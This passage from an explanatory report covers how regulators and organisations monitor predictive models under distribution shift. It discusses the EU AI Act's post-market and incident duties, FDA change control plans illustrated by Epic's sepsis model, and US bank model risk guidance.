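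Robustness covers faults and inconsistencies in both the system and its environment. The Act mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it. For the emergency software, a backup might be a fixed list of questions for dispatchers to ask when the software is unavailable.

Under Article 15, developers of systems that continue to learn after launch must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs. For example, if software that ranks emergency calls retrains every night on the day's calls, it can learn to repeat its own mistakes. When it ranks an overdose as minor, no ambulance goes and no paramedic records what was wrong, so the low ranking stays in the training data as though it had been correct.

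This rule does not cover a model that stays fixed, although work on performative prediction shows that such a model's predictions can shift the data too. Article 10 partly covers this case. When developers examine their data for bias, they must pay particular attention to cases where outputs influence future inputs. This would matter if the developer later trained a second version on a year of the software's own rankings.

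### When the deployer must stop

Deployers must use the system as the instructions describe and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 26, they must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". Their monitoring therefore depends heavily on what the developer wrote. If the instructions recommend checking only the average ranking each month, a call centre could follow them and miss the overdoses.

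The duty to stop using a system has a low threshold. It applies when a deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, as the Act's market surveillance rules define risk. The deployer must then inform the developer or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the rules) without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. The call centre would not have to prove that the software caused a death. It would probably be enough for several dispatchers to report that friends whom callers described as sleeping had in fact overdosed.

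Suspending the whole system can be broader than necessary. The grid operator in the previous section did best by bypassing its model only on cold evenings, and the call centre might likewise prefer to ignore the rankings only for callers who mention someone asleep. Article 14 requires that staff be able to override individual outputs, but Article 26 mentions only suspending the system. A call centre considering a partial bypass would be wise to consult the authority first.

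For banks and other financial institutions, compliance with the governance rules in EU financial services law counts as compliance with the monitoring duty.

### Post-market monitoring by the developer

Article 72 requires the developer to set up a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the risks. The developer must use it to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, to judge whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. The developer must also write a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation.

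Suppose the call centre receives 1,000 life-threatening calls a month and the software ranks 30 of them too low, in line with the declared 3%. The opioid adds 100 overdoses a month, and the software ranks 60 of those too low. The rate is now

(30 + 60) ÷ (1,000 + 100) = 8.2%.

To calculate this, the developer needs to know which calls were truly life-threatening. Hospitals have that information, but the call centre may not. Article 72 says that deployers "may" provide data and that developers may use other sources, but it gives developers no right to demand hospital records. A developer would be wise to secure access to these records in its contracts before launch.

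The Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months of logs would be enough to show a sudden change but not to compare this January with last January, so a developer who expects seasonal patterns needs to keep logs for longer than the minimum.

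### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Article 73 requires the developer to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. A serious incident is an event involving an AI system, including a malfunction, that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

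| Event | Latest time for the report, counted from awareness of the incident |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, meaning a breach that harms people's collective interests across several member states | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are the latest allowed. The developer must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

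Deployers must immediately inform the developer of a serious incident, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the developer, the reporting duty passes to the deployer. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's account of the Commission's draft guidance, this applies when the developer has not answered within 24 hours. An authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report.

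The developer must also investigate, take corrective action, and inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A developer who retrained the emergency software overnight might save lives, but might also destroy the only copy of the model that made the errors. Keeping a copy and informing the authority before the update would allow a quick fix and preserve the evidence. Under the AI Act, developers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, while device law governs reports of injuries.

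Incident reports are a poor way to detect drift. Even when the emergency software worked as declared, it ranked 30 life-threatening calls a month too low, so a death after one such call looks like an ordinary error. Someone has to count these calls to notice that they have risen from 30 to 90 a month. An incident report may prompt that count, but the developer's monitoring plan should already have required it.

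### What if the world changes and the system does not?

Before a high-risk system launches, the developer or an outside body must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, including emergency calls, the developer does the assessment itself. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system after launch that the developer did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. The spread of the opioid is not a change to an AI system, so it is not a substantial modification. Article 43 therefore does not require a new conformity assessment, even though the error rate has nearly tripled.

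The opioid does not alter the intended purpose. That purpose includes the "context and conditions of use", but only as the developer specifies them in its documents, and events in the city do not change those documents. Even if they did, the definition would still require a change to the system.

A partial exception applies where an independent assessor, called a notified body, has issued a certificate. The certificate lasts at most five years for Annex I systems and four for Annex III systems, and extending it requires a re-assessment. The notified body can also suspend or withdraw the certificate if it finds the system no longer meets the requirements. The emergency software has no certificate because its developer assessed it internally.

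| Event | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|
| The opioid spreads and the model stays the same | No |
| The developer retrains the model as planned in the first assessment | No |
| The developer retrains the model without having planned to | Yes, if this affects compliance or alters the intended purpose |
| The call centre retrains the model itself | Yes, on the same test, and the call centre takes on the developer's duties |
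| A notified body's certificate expires | A re-assessment, if the developer wants an extension |

Even without a new assessment, a developer with reason to consider that its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it (Article 20). This duty applies whatever caused the failure, provided that "perform consistently" covers performance after a shift. A conformity assessment checks every requirement through a set procedure before launch, but after a shift the Act relies on the developer to notice the problem and admit that the system no longer complies.

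The rules can also discourage developers from repairing a model, because retraining it on overdose calls may require a new assessment, while leaving it alone does not. The extra assessment is still reasonable, since a retrained model can get worse at something else, such as recognising strokes. Its cost is also modest when the developer carries it out internally. Developers of systems that continue to learn can avoid it by planning ahead, because Article 43 does not count changes they have set out in advance as substantial modifications. US device rules similarly let a regulator authorise planned changes beforehand. The same shift may therefore trigger a new assessment for a system that learns, if it changes the model in ways that go beyond the plan, but not for a fixed model, which it leaves unchanged.

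### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It delays the start of the high-risk duties by 16 months from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, and by 12 months from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products.

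The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to require guidance and a voluntary template instead, by 2 September 2027. The stated aim is to let developers tailor monitoring to their own organisation, though the plan remains compulsory. Without a common format, authorities will find it harder to compare developers' plans. Developers of Annex III systems may also have only three months between the guidance and their deadline.

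Another change applies when a deployer modifies a system so much that the deployer takes on the developer's duties. The original developer must now tell the deployer about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. The original developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

Published timelines differ on when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026, but it predates the amendment. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 and August 2028 for incident reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same two dates for high-risk obligations as a whole.

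Article 113, in the version that the European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted, makes the Act apply generally from 2 August 2026 and postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reporting, are in Chapter IX, so formally they have applied since 2 August 2026. But both concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, the rule that makes a system high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. The requirements against which a developer would monitor are also postponed, because they are in Section 2. Until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk, so in practice monitoring and incident reporting start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

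### The draft standards

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general requirements into technical steps. Once the Official Journal publishes a reference to a standard, authorities presume that a system following that standard meets the requirements it covers.

In May 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated a draft on risk management, prEN 18228 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). Like product safety standards, it has the developer identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and evaluate the risks that remain. It also covers testing in real-world conditions and collecting and reviewing information after launch. The draft requires developers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

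For the emergency software, the developer would have to state in advance the maximum rate of wrongly low rankings it would accept, and support that figure with evidence. The draft includes a process for updating the criteria. Updates are useful when knowledge improves, but a reviewer should look closely if a developer raises the limit from 4% to 9% just after the error rate reaches 8%.

The draft describes the state of the art as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice", which need not include experimental research. Developers who follow the draft would therefore not have to adopt each new method for detecting drift as soon as researchers publish it.

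In May 2026, prEN 18228 was at the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies review and comment on a draft. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* still lists it as a draft, so it does not yet offer a presumption of conformity. It refers to a companion draft, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. A second part of that series is to cover accuracy and robustness, the subject closest to distribution shift, but that part's current status is uncertain.

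### The case for the delay and the case against

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU justify the delay mainly on the grounds that standards and national authorities were not ready in time. They argue that without these, compliance costs more than expected and countries may interpret the rules differently. A developer would have had to work out for itself how to show that its system's accuracy was "appropriate", and one country's authority might have accepted an answer that another rejected. Some countries might have had no authority ready to receive an incident report.

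The argument is strongest for the technical requirements on data, accuracy and robustness. It is weaker for the question of how much risk is acceptable, because prEN 18228 leaves that to developers and would still do so in its final form. It is weaker still for basic monitoring, because a company can count wrongly ranked calls or report a death without a harmonised standard, though it does need an authority to report to.

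Another argument against the amendment's delay is that it gives developers more time to obtain an exemption. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, so a system used by a city-run call centre would eventually be covered, but one used by a private ambulance company might never be.

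This exemption covers the systems that most need monitoring for distribution shift, because the training data of an unchanged model grow more out of date each year. A developer who updates an old model to cope with new conditions may lose the exemption if the update counts as a significant design change. According to the amendment's recitals, the exemption covers a type of system, not just the copies already sold. The developer of the emergency software could therefore sell one copy to a private ambulance company on 1 December 2027 and go on selling the same version to others for years without ever writing a monitoring plan under the Act.

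## How do medical regulators oversee models that change or degrade?

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works best when it starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use to store patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses those records to score each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although the FDA had not authorised it as a medical device.

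Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, covering 38,455 stays, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

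Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or two-thirds, yet it flagged 18% of all stays. About one alert in eight was correct. The team also measured what the model added to ordinary care, and found that it flagged 183 patients whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the gap between their results comes from how each side defined sepsis. In Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise. A model can score worse at a new hospital because the hospital defines the outcome differently,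 even if the patients are the same.

How well a model works also depends on the patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the Epic sepsis model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Those tests may have differed in method, so a comparison of hospitals within one network is better evidence. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes such a comparison, in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once.

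### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version had "static coefficients", so every hospital ran the same formula. The new version trains on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To compare the systems fairly, they set each system's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases there.

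| Health system | Threshold needed | AUC | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. The sites' thresholds also differ so much that a score of 20 would trigger an alert only in Michigan. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected.

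These results may slightly overstate the model's performance. The clinical definition counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders a culture and gives antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, so the patient may count as a correct prediction partly because of the alert, which is another case of performative prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues looked for signs of this effect and found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch. All four systems had also used alerts from the old version, so doctors had less reason to change their habits. A larger limitation is that the model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. In Michigan, the analysis excluded 30% of sepsis cases for this reason.

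By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the better second version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### The regulator's dilemma

If a regulator forbids changes to an authorised model, hospitals keep using the version that the evidence describes, but that evidence becomes less relevant as patients, equipment and treatments change. Letting the developer retrain the model freely means it can keep up with those changes, but hospitals are then using a version that nobody outside the company has reviewed.

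The FDA ordinarily requires a developer to make a new submission before any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That is sensible for a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for years, but for a machine learning model it can mean a new submission for each significant round of retraining. A developer might then wait to submit several improvements at once, leaving hospitals with the outdated version in the meantime.

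A developer can submit a **predetermined change control plan** to the FDA along with the device. The FDA reviews the planned changes, and the developer can then make them without a new submission if it follows the plan. The FDA proposed this approach in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022.

The FDA published its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The reissue has the same three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. It also keeps a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

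The guidance is not binding, but a plan has legal force once the FDA authorises it. A device that departs from its plan will generally count as "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seek a court order or seize the product.

### A plan for new X-ray machines

One scenario in the 2024 guidance concerns software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. A tube that ends in a lung instead of the stomach can kill a patient, so the software moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The developer has tested it only with certain X-ray machines, and wants to improve its sensitivity and add more machines later. The FDA leaves the figures blank. In the version below, the software finds 90% of misplaced tubes on the original machines, and new machines produce sharper images with different contrast. This is covariate shift, because the images change but the definition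 of a misplaced tube stays the same.

In the **description of modifications**, the developer lists each planned change and what it should achieve. For example, it might propose retraining the model for X-ray machines that meet a stated minimum resolution. The FDA recommends that the developer propose only a limited number of specific changes that it can test. The developer also states how often it expects to update the model, whether software or people will do so, and whether all hospitals will get the same version. Local versions are possible, but the developer must explain what conditions at a hospital would justify one.

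**Modification protocol.** This part sets out how the developer will make and test each change:

- *Data management* covers where new images come from, who decides whether a tube is misplaced, and how the developer keeps test images away from the people training the model.
- *Retraining* covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers the work, such as a certain number of new images or evidence of drift.
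- *Performance evaluation* covers the metrics, the statistical tests and the result that the new model must achieve.
- *Update procedures* cover how hospitals learn of the change, how the developer revises the instructions, and how it monitors the new version.

The performance criteria need particular care because a good model can fail them if the developer collects too few images. In the FDA's scenario, the software must perform equally well, in a statistical sense, on old and new machines. The developer might require that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity stay above 88%, two percentage points below the original figure. If the retrained model finds 368 of 400 misplaced tubes, its sensitivity is 92% and the lower end is about 89%, so it passes. If it finds 92 of 100, the sensitivity is the same but the lower end is about 86%, so it fails and the developer can't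 use the plan.

The FDA also expects the developer to compare the new model with both the original and the most recent version. Without the comparison to the original, a model could lose one point of sensitivity at each of five updates and pass every time. If the new model misses its target and the developer cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, the developer must record the failure and leave the old version in place.

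In the **impact assessment**, the developer compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits against the risks, and explains how the tests control those risks. The developer then assesses the combined effect of the changes. For example, retraining for higher sensitivity could produce more false alarms, and the new machines could add to them. Each increase might be tolerable alone, but together they would fill the radiologist's queue with normal images.

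### Which changes fall outside the plan

A change can fall outside a plan because the plan doesn't include it or because the developer doesn't follow the agreed method. The rows below apply rulings from several of the FDA's scenarios to the feeding-tube software.

| Change | New submission? |
|---|---|
| Retraining for an X-ray machine that fits the description, with all targets met | No |
| The same retraining, but with a different method of deciding which tubes are misplaced | Yes |
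| Adding a function that detects a collapsed lung | Yes |
| Accepting images from a new kind of camera or scanner | Yes |
| Extending use to patients outside the original intended population | Yes |
| Offering the software directly to patients | Yes |

The second row applies even though the new method could be better than the old one, because the FDA agreed to the change based on the test that came with it. A developer free to choose a new ground truth after seeing the results could choose one that makes its model look good.

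The collapsed-lung function in the FDA's scenario falls outside the plan for another reason. It does a different job from the feeding-tube function, so it needs a new submission even though it is equally accurate and uses the same database of images.

A developer can bring a device to market through the US 510(k) pathway by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the law requires the developer to compare against the version from before any changes made under that plan. Once a changed version has gone through a later FDA review, other developers can use it for comparison.

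The FDA will also consider plans to update a model automatically, and suggests that developers set limits on such updates. Regulators then have to rely even more on the protocol, because a new version might affect patients before anyone reviews it.

### What a plan cannot do

A change control plan allows the developer to retrain the model but does not require it. Under the guidance, a developer who chooses not to make a planned change has not deviated from the plan. If a hospital's new X-ray machines reduce the software's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the developer might decide not to use an authorised remedy because it costs too much. Other duties to keep the device safe and effective still apply, but the plan sets no deadline for the developer to act.

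Plans also cover only the changes that people foresaw. New scanners are easy to anticipate because manufacturers release them regularly, but a new disease that changes how lungs look on an X-ray would be harder to describe in advance. A developer could write a broad plan that allows retraining for any change in patients or equipment, but the FDA would then have little to review. The agency prefers plans limited to a few specific changes, which it can review meaningfully but which cover fewer kinds of shift.

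The EU's AI Act similarly does not treat changes that developers set out in advance as substantial modifications. Under both systems, developers benefit from planning ahead but have little reason to look for shifts that would oblige them to do more work.

The FDA names the plan and its version in the device's authorisation letter, and recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes and tests. Labels should tell users that the device has a plan and that updates may alter its performance. A hospital can therefore find out before buying whether the developer has a quick way to repair a model, which helps when comparing two products with the same AUC.

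### Monitoring after release

In January 2025 the FDA published a broader draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions: Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. It covers an AI device from design to use in hospitals and encourages developers to describe in their submissions how they will monitor performance after release. As a draft, it only proposed what the agency might later recommend. Greenlight Guru's *FDA Guidances on AI-Enabled Devices* (2025) lists it beside the change control guidance. Monitoring can show that a model needs to change, and a change control plan can allow that change.

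In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), issued on 30 September, the FDA observed that developers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked which measures people use in practice, where their data come from, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance declines. It particularly wanted methods that hospitals already use at scale. The document proposes no policy. The FDA's questions about how to define degradation suggest it had no settled answer, although hundreds of AI devices were already in use.

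On 3 December 2026, the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, puts the number of authorised AI devices at over 1,600 and describes a project with participating hospitals, more than 12 months of data, and public dashboards and reports. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027, so the first useful results will not come soon. The project could give the FDA evidence that does not come through the developers, but hospitals that volunteer probably have better data and more specialists than those that don't.

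ECRI had already opened its own problem-reporting network to AI errors in August 2026. Such reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate because no one knows how many errors went unreported.

### Looser rules for some tools, new questions about others

While building this monitoring, the FDA has also relaxed its oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review for themselves, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. The reasoning is that a doctor who understands why a tool recommends a drug can reject a bad recommendation. This works for errors that appear on the screen but less well for missed cases, because the doctor has nothing to review when a model raises no alert. In Michigan, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases this way. A doctor also cannot tell from one patient that a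 tool's error rate has doubled.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The paper includes questions about risk assessment, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper's two scales for judging risk, which measure how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the scales but warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

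A device's independence also affects how easily people can notice distribution shift. If a radiologist edits every draft report, the number of corrections will probably rise when the model gets worse, but there are no such corrections to count when a device sends its reports straight to patients. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper received more than 500 comments, with competing advice. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

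A written report also has no single correct wording to score against. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an FDA research contract under which several language models would assess AI-written radiology reports from a million examinations. This jury of models could check far more reports than doctors have time to read. But if the models share a weakness, such as little exposure to a new disease, they could agree on a wrong assessment.

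### Evidence from recalls, incident reports and hospitals

Recalls are one measure of how often authorised devices fail. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had 182 recalls in total, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Such early failures suggest that the fault was present at launch, or that hospitals differed from the test setting from the start. Slow drift would usually take longer to appear, and it may never lead to a recall if nobody measures it.

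Incident reports are even less informative. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the incidents. Another 148 reports, more than a third of the total, did not contain enough information to tell. The FDA's reporting system developed around devices that break, and a leaking pump is easier to report than a slight decline in the accuracy of a model's predictions.

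Hospitals could fill part of this gap by testing models on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that hospitals commonly introduce sepsis tools without doing so. They cite a national survey by Nong and colleagues (2025), *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, which found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked accuracy on local data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test, so patients at poorer hospitals are less likely to have this protection. Most hospitals that used models got them from the company that supplies their records software, which makes a model easy to switch on and gives the hospital little reason to review it separately.

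### When the hospital sees the shift first

A hospital usually learns before the developer does of changes such as new X-ray machines, a new cancer ward or a different way for nurses to record temperatures. But the developer knows how the model works and is often the only one able to repair it. US device rules put most duties on the developer, who must investigate complaints and correct faults. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but this duty does not cover a decline in accuracy that has not hurt anyone. The change control guidance touches on this problem by calling for developers to explain how they will track wrong diagnoses that do not qualify as adverse events.

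Responsibility should depend partly on who caused the change. If the label of the feeding-tube software lists compatible X-ray machines and a hospital connects a different one, it is using the software outside the conditions the FDA reviewed. The hospital should test the software first or ask the developer to. If the machines stay the same but the patients change, the hospital has done nothing wrong, and the label may contain no warning. The developer then has the stronger duty, but it can act only if someone tells it about the change.

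Hospitals and developers would each struggle to detect every drop in performance alone. In a hospital that sees 20 misplaced tubes a month, software with 90% sensitivity misses two on average, and software with 80% sensitivity misses four. But software that still has 90% sensitivity will miss four or more in about one month in eight by chance, so one such month is weak evidence of a decline. A developer with data from 50 such hospitals would expect 100 misses a month and would quickly notice a rise to 200 if sensitivity fell to 80% everywhere. If it fell at only one hospital, the expected total would rise to 102, which would not look unusual. Developers are therefore better placed to detect shifts that affect every hospital, and hospitals to notice local ones, provided that hospitals check and developers break down their figures by site.

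It is reasonable for the hospital to watch for local changes and stop using the model when it looks unsafe, and for the developer to investigate, warn other customers and repair it. Giving hospitals all the work would be unfair to small ones, which may have no statistician. If developers did it all, they would need a steady flow of patient data, which raises privacy questions, and they would be judging their own products. The hospital's power to stop is important because it often has no other remedy. A hospital running the first Epic model could raise the threshold or switch off the alert, but it could not retrain the formula.

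None of this happens automatically, and it is best arranged before the purchase. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker of ECRI advised buyers to agree on how to spot failures and who has the authority to switch a device off. For the feeding-tube software, the contract could require the hospital to report new X-ray machines before connecting them, and the developer to supply sensitivity figures for each site. It could also name a radiologist who may switch the software off at night without waiting for the developer.

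## How do banks manage models when economic conditions change?

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to price investments and to estimate how much they will lose when borrowers don't repay. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on credit scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, extended this oversight to every stage from a model's design to its daily use.

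In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions that rely on incorrect or misused model outputs. They warned that a bank may misuse a model by using it outside the environment it was designed for, and that this may happen "inadvertently as market conditions or customer behavior changes", which describes distribution shift. They expected banks to test models in conditions beyond the ordinary and to review each one at least once a year.

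In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, SR 26-2. It keeps most of the main ideas but leaves banks to decide how to apply them.

### How much scrutiny a model gets

Under SR 26-2, the scrutiny a model gets depends on its inherent risk, its exposure and its purpose. Inherent risk comes from the model itself, such as its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. Exposure is how much business depends on the model's output, which a bank can often measure by the size of a loan portfolio. A model whose purpose is to help a bank manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one with a different purpose. Exposure and purpose together determine how material the model is.

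Suppose a bank with $60 billion in assets has lent $10 billion of it on credit cards. It forecasts the share of card debt it will lose over the next year with a simple model:

loss rate = 1% + 0.5 × unemployment rate.

At 4% unemployment, the model predicts a loss of 3%, or $300 million. The formula is simple, but it depends on the assumption that the relationship between unemployment and defaults will stay the same. The exposure is large, and the bank uses the forecast to decide how much money to set aside, so the model needs thorough oversight.

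If the bank used the same formula only for a $20 million trial of a new card, it could consider the model immaterial. It might then do little more than list the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. Watching for those conditions is easy to neglect, because a trial can grow into a $2 billion business without anyone changing the model.

### Validation and monitoring

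Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If a bank urgently needs to use the model sooner, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

Reviewers first check whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense, which is called conceptual soundness. For the card model, they would ask why unemployment is the only input and whether the training data include a severe recession. *Forecasting Credit Card Portfolio Losses in the Great Recession* shows that models fitted to years without a significant downturn could severely underpredict the losses of 2007–09.

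Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. The bank sets thresholds for acceptable error, and if errors persistently exceed them, it may need to adjust or rebuild the model. In lending, a borrower can keep paying for years before defaulting, so SR 11-7 called for "early warning" measures that start soon after a model's launch to supplement longer tests.

Through ongoing monitoring, banks check whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, markets or the relevance of its data change. Some of these changes are visible before any loan goes bad. For example, a bank that starts offering credit cards to students knows immediately that its mix of borrowers will change. A change in how unemployed people handle their debts is harder to see, and the bank may need statistical tests to distinguish it from chance.

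### Who can challenge a model

Supervisors call the critical review of models "effective challenge". Reviewers evaluate a model's risk and get the bank to make appropriate changes, from development through to monitoring. They need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about those changes.

A reviewer of the card model needs enough expertise to notice that the formula has no track record at 14% unemployment. She also needs independence, because she may hesitate to recommend a higher loss forecast if her bonus depends on the card division's profits. Finally, she needs enough standing in the bank that the division can't ignore her report.

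The people who use a model can also challenge it, but the Federal Reserve and OCC observed in 2011 that users seldom question results that favour them. A bank's credit card division, for example, would probably dispute a forecast of $800 million in losses but accept one of $200 million.

SR 11-7 discussed separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority for reviewers. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is sensible because a separate department can still do a poor review, but an outsider can check an organisation chart more easily than the rigour of a review.

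### Models that fail together

A bank that validates each model carefully can still miss the risk that several will fail at once, which SR 26-2 calls aggregate risk. This risk arises when models feed into one another or share data, assumptions or methods.

Suppose the bank also has loss models for car loans and mortgages, and that each of its three models has a 5% chance of failing badly in any year. If the failures were independent, all three would fail in the same year about once in 8,000 years. If all three use the same unemployment forecast and fail whenever it does, they would fail together about once in 20 years. The bank would then face losses on all three types of loan at once, with too little set aside for any of them.

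An inventory of models can reveal links between them if it records where each model gets its inputs, as SR 11-7 recommended. The bank could then give some models different economic inputs, but models trained on the same ten calm years would still all lack data from a downturn. A bank should also look for links among models it considers immaterial, because 20 small models that use the same data can add up to a large exposure.

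### What happened to bank models in 2020

US unemployment jumped from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.7% in April. *Model Risk Under CECL* (Canals-Cerdá, 2026) compares this jump with forecasts from a long-running survey of professional forecasters. Their average forecast of unemployment a year ahead was off by 9 percentage points, after never being off by more than 4 before the pandemic.

CECL is a US accounting rule that requires banks to reserve money for the losses they expect over a loan's whole life. The largest banks had just adopted it when the pandemic began. Adopting it raised their reserves by about 30% on average, and worsening economic forecasts pushed reserves much higher by the middle of 2020. But the expected losses did not come, and the rate at which banks wrote off bad loans, already at a record low, fell further.

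In *Credit Card Delinquencies Decline and Defaults Remain Resistant to the Pandemic*, Becnel (2021) reports that late card payments fell in 2020, unlike in past recessions, and attributes the drop to federal relief and forbearance, which lets borrowers postpone payments.

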